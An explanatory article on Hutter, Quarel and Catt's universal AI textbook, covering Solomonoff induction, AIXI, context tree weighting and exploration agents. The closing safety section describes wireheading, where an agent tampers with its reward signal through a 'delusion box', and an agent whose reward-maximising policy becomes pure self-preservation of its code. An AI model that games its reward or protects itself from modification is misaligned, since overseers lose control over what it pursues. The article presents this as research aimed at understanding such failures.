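# An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence: the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt

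## The book and its theory of prediction

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* is a textbook by Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Chapman & Hall/CRC published the roughly 500-page book in May 2024 for readers at late-undergraduate level. It teaches universal artificial intelligence (UAI), the theory of agents that learn to act well in any computable environment. The theory's central agent, AIXI, maximises expected total reward under a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Hutter, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind and honorary professor at the Australian National University, first presented the theory in 2000.

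The publisher's listing for Hutter and colleagues shows sixteen chapters in six parts:

- Introduction (chapters 1 and 2), including a long background chapter on the mathematics, probability, information theory and computability theory that the rest needs
- Algorithmic Prediction (3 to 5), on Bayesian sequence prediction and an algorithm called context tree weighting
- A Family of Universal Agents (6 to 10), on AIXI, its optimality, other agents and the multi-agent setting
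- Approximating Universal Agents (11 to 13)
- Alternative Approaches (14), on feature reinforcement learning
- Safety and Discussion (15 and 16), on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the philosophy of AI

Hutter had already written a 300-page monograph, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He calls the new book both a prequel and a sequel to it, rather than a second edition. It introduces the prerequisites much more gently and covers the twenty years of work that followed, which he says makes it both easier and harder than the old one. The new material includes context tree weighting, the "grain of truth" problem (roughly, whether agents that learn about one another can have the others' actual behaviour among their hypotheses), and practical approximations with pseudo-code and links to some implementations in Java and C. A commenter under *new intro textbook on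 aixi*, the announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong, says the 2024 book has fewer convergence results and is less optimistic about convergence guarantees because Jan Leike's critical work on universal priors appeared between the two books.

### Agents, environments and programs

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Rewards can be rare. In chess the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. A policy is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. The theory describes the environment as a probability distribution over percepts and requires only that this distribution be computable. To choose well, an agent has to predict the results of its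 actions, so prediction comes first. It is simplest to study without actions, where the problem is to find the probability of each possible x_t given the symbols x_1 to x_(t−1).

The theory relies mainly on two ideas from computer science, the universal Turing machine and Kolmogorov complexity. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other one if its input begins with a description of the machine to imitate, much as a personal computer runs Lisp programs through a Lisp interpreter. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity, while a typical string of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million, because no description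 is much shorter than the string itself. The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. This guarantees that the sum of 2^(−length) over all of them is at most 1, so the theory can later use program lengths to assign probabilities.

No program computes K. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove this by contradiction. If K were computable, a program could search for the first number whose complexity is at least m. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus a description of m, which takes about 2 log m bits. For large m the total is far less than m bits, which contradicts the number's complexity being at least m.

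### The Bayesian mixture and how fast it learns

Suppose that an unknown distribution μ generates the data, and that μ belongs to a countable list of candidates. Each candidate ν has a positive prior weight w_ν, and the weights sum to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability under ν that the data begin with x. After the data x have come in, Bayes' rule changes the weight of ν to w_ν ν(x) / ξ(x). The mixture's prediction for the next symbol is the average of the candidates' predictions under these new weights.

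Three coins land heads with probability 1/2, 1 and 0, and have prior weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Someone picks one of them and throws three heads, an outcome with probability 1/8, 1 and 0 for the respective coins. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior weights gives 1/16, 1/4 and 0, and dividing by their sum, 5/16, gives posterior weights of 1/5, 4/5 and 0. The next throw therefore lands heads with probability 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 0.9. A tail on that throw would rule out the two-headed coin and leave the fair coin with all the weight.

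The main theorem bounds the total error that such a mixture can make, and the proof is short.

1. ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of the terms is w_μ μ(x). Hence ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) for every x. The literature calls this property dominance.
2. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w_μ).
3. Now average both sides over sequences of length n drawn from μ. The left side becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ξ from μ, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only if they agree. The right side is a constant and stays as it was.
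4. The probability of a sequence is a product of one-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. So the divergence in step 3 equals the sum, over all n steps, of the expected divergence between the two one-step predictions.

The total expected divergence from the true μ is thus at most ln(1/w_μ), however large n becomes. With weights w_μ = 2^(−K(μ)), this bound is K(μ) ln 2, so the divergence due to not knowing the source is at most the length of the source's shortest description, converted from bits to nats. The summed squared differences between predicted and true probabilities never exceed the divergence, so the same bound applies to them. Li and Teng (2026) cite Theorem 3.2.3 of the textbook for this inequality in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*.

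The coins show how tight this bound can be. If the real coin is two-headed, the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2, then 3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and so on. The total divergence approaches ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which is exactly ln(1/w_μ) for a prior weight of 1/4. The squared errors add up to about 0.71.

Because the total error over an infinite sequence is finite, the errors must die out. The expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by more than ε is at most K(μ) ln 2 / ε². For a source with a 500-bit description and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 35,000 steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that prediction succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it. As Hutter points out in his slides, however, the theorem does not determine when the errors will occur. A source that behaves simply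 for a long time and then changes its rule can cause some of them late in the sequence.

Averaging over hypotheses also matters. An alternative, which is the idea behind the minimum description length principle, is to predict with the single hypothesis that best combines simplicity and fit. According to the slides, the corresponding bound for that method is 8/w_μ, without the logarithm, and learning can actually be exponentially slower.

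Another version of the bound does not assume a true distribution. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, scores each prediction by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Dominance then implies that on every sequence the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any candidate i by at most −log w(i). The mixture therefore predicts badly only where every candidate of reasonable weight also predicts badly.

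### Solomonoff induction

The predictions depend on the list of candidate hypotheses. In a 1964 paper, Ray Solomonoff in effect proposed including all computable hypotheses. The standard weights, known as the universal prior, give each hypothesis ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter often presents this prior as a compromise between Epicurus' advice to keep every theory consistent with the data and Occam's preference for the simplest.

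A second definition starts from a machine instead of a list. Take a universal machine that reads its input bit by bit, never takes back what it has printed and is free to run forever (a monotone machine). Now feed it fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program p of length ℓ(p) turns up on the input with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

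The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. One half of this holds because the flips spell out a description of any given ν with probability about 2^(−K(ν)), and later flips can supply whatever randomness ν requires. So M(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x). This is the same dominance property as before, and the error bound follows with an added constant. For a sequence with no randomness, such as the digits of π, M soon assigns nearly all its probability to the correct next digit.

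M falls slightly short of being a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then halt, or run on forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x), but they contribute neither to M(x0) nor to M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x). A function with such a shortfall is a semimeasure. (Some authors have since read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.)

Sterkenburg explains that no program can list exactly the hypotheses that have no shortfall, so the problem can't be solved by keeping only those. If a program could list them, a diagonal argument would construct another one missing from the list. Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by also admitting the hypotheses that do have a shortfall. A program can list this larger class, and the mixture over it belongs to the class itself.

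Even so, nobody can compute the predictions. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p prints x. The running total rises towards M(x), but we never know how much is missing, because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so. A cleverer definition would not help, for a reason Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose that some computable predictor converged to the right answer on every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, appending a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges to the right answer on it. So no computable predictor can be universal in this sense. In Sterkenburg's view, Levin's move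 does not avoid this problem, because a generalisation of Putnam's argument also applies to it.

He also has a reservation about the word "universal". The guarantee covers only computable sources, so it rests on an assumption about the world. The assumption is very broad, and Hutter argues that it allows for all valid theories of physics, but the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, does not share the computational limits of statisticians. Sterkenburg's loss bound partly answers this objection because it compares the mixture with rival predictors rather than with nature. However, the bound covers only computable rivals, and the mixture itself is not computable.

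Only approximations of Solomonoff induction can be run, and approximation can weaken the error bound. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose total KL divergence from the ideal mixture ξ, on data drawn from ξ, is at most η. In a particular environment μ, its total squared error can be of order K(μ) + η·2^(K(μ)), and they prove that the exponential term is unavoidable for infinitely many environments. Their construction takes an opening sequence that is very improbable under ξ but certain under μ, and replaces the predictions that follow it with coin flips for a long stretch. This adds little to the average error under ξ, but its full effect occurs in μ. Averaged over environments using the prior weights, the extra error is only of order η. A good approximation can therefore perform well on average and still fail badly in a complex environment, even though the exact mixture's guarantee still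 holds there.

### How much the choice of machine matters

K(x) and the prior both depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter. If the interpreter takes c bits in each direction, complexities differ by at most c, prior weights by a factor of at most about 2^c, and error bounds by about c ln 2. Sunehag and Hutter, in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), therefore refer to a set of Solomonoff priors that differ only by a multiplicative constant.

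The constant can be arbitrarily large, so it may offer little reassurance. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a "natural" machine on which a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones, and a "gruesome" machine on which the second string is simpler. After a run of zeros, the two machines can give different predictions for the next bit, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the natural one. Defenders reply that all Solomonoff priors converge to the same predictions as data accumulate, so the subjective element disappears.

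The reply is correct about the limit but doesn't settle what happens in the short run. In his slides, Hutter suggests calling a system natural if its interpreter on an agreed reference machine takes less than, say, 100,000 bits. An allowance of that size can add as much as about 69,000 to the bound on total error. That is negligible over an infinite sequence, but it makes the bound useless for someone with only a few thousand observations. Hutter says the dependence is often but not always harmless, and as a practical remedy he suggests putting existing knowledge in front of the data so that the sequence is no longer short.

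Averaging over all universal machines instead of picking one also leaves a choice to make, because each machine must be given a weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that a prior over all universal machines produces the same class of priors as before.

### Context tree weighting

The book deals with incomputability, at least for prediction, by shrinking the list of hypotheses until the mixture takes little computation. It devotes two chapters to context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm that does this for sequences of bits, published by Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens in 1995. The details below follow *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) by Joel Veness and colleagues, which uses CTW to model the environment in a runnable approximation of AIXI.

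The smallest component is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which predicts throws of a coin of unknown bias. After a zeros and b ones, it gives a probability of (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) that the next bit is a one. It is also a Bayesian mixture, but over every possible bias, with a prior that favours the extremes. On a run of ones, its successive probabilities for a one are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8. The first three match those of the three-coin mixture above. After that, the KT estimator gives lower probabilities than the mixture, because it spreads its prior over a continuum of biases and assigns no positive probability to "always ones" itself. Its total loss on such a run keeps growing as half the logarithm of the length, while the three-coin mixture's loss never exceeds ln 4.

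In most sequences, the next bit depends on earlier ones. A prediction suffix tree models this by letting the bias depend on the most recent bits. A path from the root follows the latest bit, then the one before it, and so on to a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. A tree might have one leaf for "the last bit was 1" and two for "the last bit was 0", one for each value of the bit before that, so the number of bits used can vary with the context. The prior weight of a tree is 2^(−length of its code). The code uses one bit per node to record whether the node splits, except at the maximum depth D, where nodes cannot split and need no bit. Larger trees have longer codes and so less weight. Rathmanner and Hutter point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that this code length takes the place of Kolmogorov complexity.

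The number of trees is the obstacle. A tree of depth at most D is either a single leaf or a pair of trees of depth at most D − 1, so the count goes 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 and passes 200 billion at depth 6. CTW never visits them one by one. It keeps a single full tree of depth D, stores at each node the counts of zeros and ones that followed that context, and computes for each node s a weighted probability of the bits seen there:

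P_w(s) = 1/2 · P_kt(s) + 1/2 · P_w(s0) · P_w(s1).

The first term stands for stopping at s and treating all its bits as flips of one coin. The second stands for splitting further by one more bit of context. At depth D no split is possible, so P_w is the KT probability.

As an example of the recursion, let D = 1 and let the data be 101010, preceded by a 0 that serves only as context. If all six bits are modelled as tosses of one coin, their KT probability is 5/1024. Splitting on the previous bit separates the three ones, which each follow a 0, from the three zeros, which each follow a 1. Each group has a KT probability of 5/16, and the product is 100/1024. With equal prior weights, the posterior odds are therefore 20 to 1 in favour of splitting. The probability that the next bit is a one is 7/8 under the split tree, 1/2 under the unsplit tree and 6/7 under the mixture.

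Deeper trees work the same way because of the distributive law. P_w(s0) and P_w(s1) are each a sum over all subtrees below one child, so their product expands into one term for every pair of subtrees. By induction, the value at the root equals the mixture over all trees, each with its correct prior weight. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to a leaf, so an update takes time proportional to D. Adding up the trees individually would take time of order 2^(2^D). *Context Tree Switching* (2011) calls the result a "double mixture", over tree shapes and over the biases at their leaves.

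If the source is a tree with L leaves, the total excess loss after n symbols is at most the code length of the tree plus L·(½ log(n/L) + 1), provided n is at least L. For the three-leaf tree above, with D = 3, the bound is about 23 bits after 3,000 symbols. Unlike Solomonoff's bound, this one grows slowly with n, because the biases are real numbers and the estimator never learns them exactly.

CTW loses much more generality than accuracy. It covers sources whose next bit depends in a fixed way on at most the last D bits, and it misses every regularity that needs counting, arithmetic or longer memory. For example, M would learn to continue the binary digits of π because a short program prints them, but CTW at any practical depth would predict them no better than fair coin flips.

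## AIXI, its variants and its limits

Solomonoff induction predicts but never acts. AIXI feeds each possible course of action into the same kind of mixture of programs and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. For an agent that lives for m cycles, Hutter writes the choice in cycle k in one line:

a_k = arg max_(a_k) Σ_(o_k r_k) … max_(a_m) Σ_(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_(q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1…o_m r_m) 2^(−ℓ(q))

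Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, U is a universal monotone machine, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

1. The innermost sum runs over all programs q that turn the actions a_1…a_m into exactly the percepts o_1 r_1…o_m r_m. Each such program is a candidate environment and contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)). The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so every program that got them wrong has dropped out. What remains is the weight of one possible future.
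2. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future, from now until the end of the agent's life.
3. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from cycle m. For each possible history, the sum averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and the maximum picks the best action. The same happens for cycle m − 1, and so on back to k.
4. The outermost arg max returns the best action itself instead of its value.

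The weights are not quite probabilities because they have not been divided by the total weight of the history so far. Dividing them would rescale every action's value equally, which would not change the choice of action.

The order of the sums and maxima matters because it lets AIXI's later actions depend on what it has observed. Suppose a light shows "left" or "right" with equal probability, and one step later only the lever on that side gives a reward of 1. An agent that had to choose a lever in advance would expect a reward of 1/2. AIXI expects 1, because the maximum over levers lies inside the sum over what the light shows. Minimax search in chess has the same structure, but uses the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

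Versions of AIXI that have no fixed lifetime give later rewards less weight, which is called discounting. The value V(π, ν) of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the universal mixture ξ. The discount determines how far ahead the agent plans. With a factor of 0.95 per step, it plans about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter (2007) object in *Universal Intelligence* that for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. With a weight of 1/i² on step i, the horizon grows with the agent's age.

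*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with any continuous utility function of the whole history. Continuity means, roughly, that the distant future can change the utility only slightly, and it guarantees that a best policy exists.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In mathematical form, the intelligence of a policy π is

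Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν,

with the universal prior as the weights w_ν. This sum equals V(π, ξ), which is exactly the quantity that AIXI maximises. AIXI therefore gets the top score by construction, provided that the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, whose co-authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, accordingly treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

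No policy scores 0 or 1, since one computable environment always gives full reward and another always gives none, whatever the agent does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also shows that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps is enough, because discounting makes later rewards nearly worthless. Such a table exists, but no general procedure produces it. To get a usable test, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, sampled environments written in a programming language with only eight symbols.

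### Which optimality claims survive

Hutter's page for the 2005 book describes AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, in the sense that it "behaves optimally in any computable environment". This original claim goes further than saying that AIXI gets the top score on a test matched to it.

Part of the support for this was a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, even one that ignores its percepts. Suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can build an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other.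 This environment is computable because it is defined by a finite history and a single action, and the other policy does worse in it than π.

Their other main result concerns exploration. Suppose a left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a right lever gives 1. AIXI's prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that pulling the right lever leads to zero reward for ever, and only 0.1 to the truth. The right lever then has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 per step, against 0.5 for the left one, so AIXI pulls the left lever. Both hypotheses predict the same result for that action, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. AIXI therefore makes the same choice at every step and never learns that the right lever gives twice the reward. The three coins of the previous section were different because the predictor saw every throw, whatever it expected, and a wrong hypothesis lost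 weight with each one.

This result depends on the penalty being permanent. If the penalty for a bad pull lasted only one step, AIXI with a discount factor of 0.95 would value a trial at 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.53, and it would pull the right lever.

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior for any computable policy π and any small number ε. They take an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They assign this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. The resulting mixture is still universal because every computable environment has some weight, but any deviation from π now has an expected value below ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected value is above ε. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI with this prior does no better, which is worse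 than guessing at random.

The Legg–Hutter score also has the problem of depending on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI built on a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, while a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to favor it.

Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind such priors should count as unnatural, but a criterion that excludes them is hard to find. Running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the reference machine takes an interpreter roughly as long as the descriptions of π, ε and the reference machine combined. Hutter's suggested test requires an interpreter under 100,000 bits, and the dogmatic machine would probably pass it if π is simple.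 A few bits of difference hardly matter for prediction, because the data eventually outweigh them, but they can permanently affect an agent that does not explore.

Some guarantees still hold. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, so in the example it correctly learns that pulling the left lever is worth 0.5. If the environment has states from which the agent can always recover, and the agent's horizon keeps growing, then a Bayesian agent for that class of environments approaches the optimum. AIXI also remains the best policy under its own prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

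The 2024 book takes these results into account. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes an adapted draft of the book's first chapter, which calls AIXI "maximally intelligent" only "in a sense" and reports that some of AIXI's desirable properties are trivial or depend heavily on the prior. But the draft also says that AIXI will eventually do as well as the optimal agent in every environment of its class, and a page later it cites Laurent Orseau's 2010 proof that this is false. Hutter and colleagues still call AIXI the "theoretical gold standard" on the book's web page.

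### Agents that explore more

Most alternatives to AIXI are designed to make the agent explore. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data have not ruled out, so it would pull the right lever immediately. Catt reports that Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved a version of this agent asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value approaches the best achievable value. A pessimistic prior can't stop it from exploring, but it will also enter any trap for which a remaining hypothesis predicts a large reward.

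An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment, as Aslanides explains in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of these agents. It follows that policy for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward, then draws again. With the levers, it draws the favourable hypothesis one time in ten, so it first pulls the right lever after ten draws on average. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The agent gives up the Bayes-optimal balance between exploring and collecting reward, and it has no special protection against traps.

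Knowledge-seeking agents do not use rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed them as fully autonomous agents that need no teacher to hand out rewards. In the simplest versions, the agent's utility is high when a percept was improbable, so it would watch a television showing random static forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem by measuring how much each percept reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Random static does not reduce that uncertainty. Their agent learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take, and it avoids inescapable traps. In the lever example, however, there is nothing else to learn, so it would pull the right lever for an expected gain of 0.47 bits. The drawback of such agents is that they do no task except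 learning.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines the two aims by acting like AIXI but switching to a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. Its shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over time, tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the choice of machine. No deterministic agent can make the shortfall itself tend to zero in every such environment, but Catt and his co-authors showed that a randomised agent called Inq can.

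To achieve these guarantees, BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Catt also reports a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, which has led to variants that explore under a mentor's guidance. Asymptotic optimality is also an unconvincing criterion, because it compares an agent with the best that any agent could still do from its current position, which may be close to zero inside a trap. As Leike and Hutter point out, an agent can therefore meet the criterion by steering into a trap and behaving optimally there.

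All the agents above model their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically optimal, up to a small error ε, in this general setting.

### Several universal agents

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable. If two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI is not computable, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses, and the convergence results no longer apply.

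The same difficulty occurs in game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised it in 1993. They showed that players who learn by Bayes' rule can come to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, if each assigns positive probability to what the others actually do (a "grain of truth"). It is hard to find a class of strategies that meets this condition, because a best response to beliefs over a class is usually more complex than anything in the class. If we enlarge the class to include it, the new best responses fall outside again. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the simplest form of the problem, in which two agents simulate each other and neither computation ever finishes.

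Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided the regress in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle takes a number p and a program that may itself consult the oracle, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

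The oracle's random answers prevent the usual paradox. A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite. It would output 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no", so either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

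Leike and colleagues (2016) applied this to universal agents in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. With a reflective oracle, the agents' mixture over a very large class and the best response to that mixture both belong to classes that the oracle can handle, so each agent can have the others among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on their answers.

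A grain of truth does not by itself produce an equilibrium, because an agent with a dogmatic prior may never explore enough to learn how the others respond. Leike's thesis therefore uses Thompson sampling, under which play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to games whose rules the players do not know, by showing that Thompson-sampling strategies also belong to the class. The agents in all this work are still separate from the rest of the world, a common objection to the theory as a whole.

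### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI is harder to compute than Solomonoff's M. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates can move both up and down. The estimates still converge, so the predictions are limit-computable. AIXI must also compare the values of actions. If two actions have the same value, the one with the higher estimate may keep changing, so the program may never settle on a choice. AIXI is therefore not even limit-computable in general. On his page for the 2005 book, Hutter calls the finite-lifetime version limit-computable, which is correct if there are no ties.

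An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids the problem, because it can ignore small differences. A commenter under *new intro textbook on aixi* describes the loss as "not too bad", since a program can still compute a good approximation of AIXI in the limit. This helps little in practice, because no one can tell when the program's guesses have settled.

### Approximations

AIXItl, from Hutter's early work, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward, and AIXItl admits only programs proven never to overestimate that reward. It then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that, when agents are compared by such provable estimates, AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same limits. But each cycle takes time of order t·2^l,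 and for programs of only 100 bits 2^l is already about 10^30. A bad choice of machine can also make AIXItl fail. Leike's thesis constructs a "Gödel prior" that prevents it from taking any action.

The book's practical approximations of AIXI consider fewer environments. AIXI-MDP considers only those in which the next percept depends only on the last observation and action. It is computable and can work well in such environments. But in a card game where a card seen three moves ago matters, it can learn at best the closest approximation without memory of earlier moves.

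Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) presented MC-AIXI-CTW in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, when it was unclear whether the theory could lead to practical algorithms. The full account, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, appeared in a journal in 2011. The agent replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with an extension of context tree weighting that predicts the bits of the next percept from recent actions and percepts.

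It also needs a substitute for the alternating sums and maxima. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of futures by 64, so looking ten cycles ahead would mean evaluating about 10^18 of them. Monte Carlo tree search samples a small fraction instead:

1. Starting from the current history, the agent simulates a future, drawing each percept from its learned model.
2. In situations it has simulated before, it prefers actions with a high average reward so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
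3. When it reaches a new situation, it adds it to the tree and plays on at random up to the horizon.
4. It then updates the averages along the path with the total reward and starts another simulation. When time runs out, it takes the action with the best estimate.

The more simulations the agent runs, the closer this comes to the exact calculation for its model. The bonus only guides the search within simulations and does not make the agent explore more in the real environment.

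The same program learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker game with three cards) and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It learned each by trial and error, without being given the rules. These were small tests even for their time, and by 2016 reinforcement learning with neural networks had mastered many Atari games and was being used to play Go. MC-AIXI-CTW is of historical interest because it showed that a single agent derived from AIXI could learn quite different games. It also has the limits of context tree weighting.

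In feature reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a map that compresses its history into a manageable set of states, then plans as if only the current state mattered, instead of predicting from the whole history. The hard part is finding a map that discards irrelevant detail but keeps what the agent needs to predict reward. One algorithm of this kind, CTMRL, selects a single context tree rather than averaging over all of them. Catt reports that it performed comparably to MC-AIXI-CTW in far less time.

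## What the theory says about safety and control

The last two chapters of the textbook cover AGI safety and the philosophy of AI. On the book's web page, Hutter and colleagues say that it ends with three questions: whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether someone inevitably will, and what the consequences might be. The theory only partly answers the first, because AIXI is a precise definition of such an agent but no computer can run it. The second depends largely on economics and politics. Safety researchers address the third by assuming that an agent like AIXI exists and working out what it would do.

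Hutter defended this approach in his 2024 talk on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *ASI Safety via AIXI*. He argued that AIXI is possibly still the only model of superintelligence defined well enough for rigorous study. He considered only the dangers from the agent itself, not the wider social risks of AI.

The basic difficulty, known as the control problem, is already present in AIXI's formula. The formula adds up the rewards the agent receives and has no term for what the designers wanted when they decided how to give rewards. This makes no difference as long as the agent can get high rewards only by doing its task, but a very capable agent may find other ways to get them.

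### Wireheading

An agent wireheads if it raises its reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing the task. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modelled this with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything, including a constant reward of 1.

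Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects per step if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets full reward if it has no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. This threshold is about 67% for r = 0.5 and 91% for r = 0.9.

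Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, so it programs the box to show that the goal has been achieved. Another tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything new about the world from observations it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may suit AGI best.

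Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. If the only alternative to the agent's present code is a "simpleton" program that sets the reward to 0, the agent gets full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact. Its best policy is then the same as for an agent that aims only to survive. This result is for a special case and an agent that already knows its environment. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the delusion box exists, but AIXI with an unfavourable prior might never explore that much.

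One alternative is to define the goal over the state of the world instead of over observations. Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). A chess agent of this kind values a won position on the board, so it gains nothing from a sensor that falsely shows a win. The proposal requires an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. A harder problem is writing down a utility function for a goal such as making people happy.

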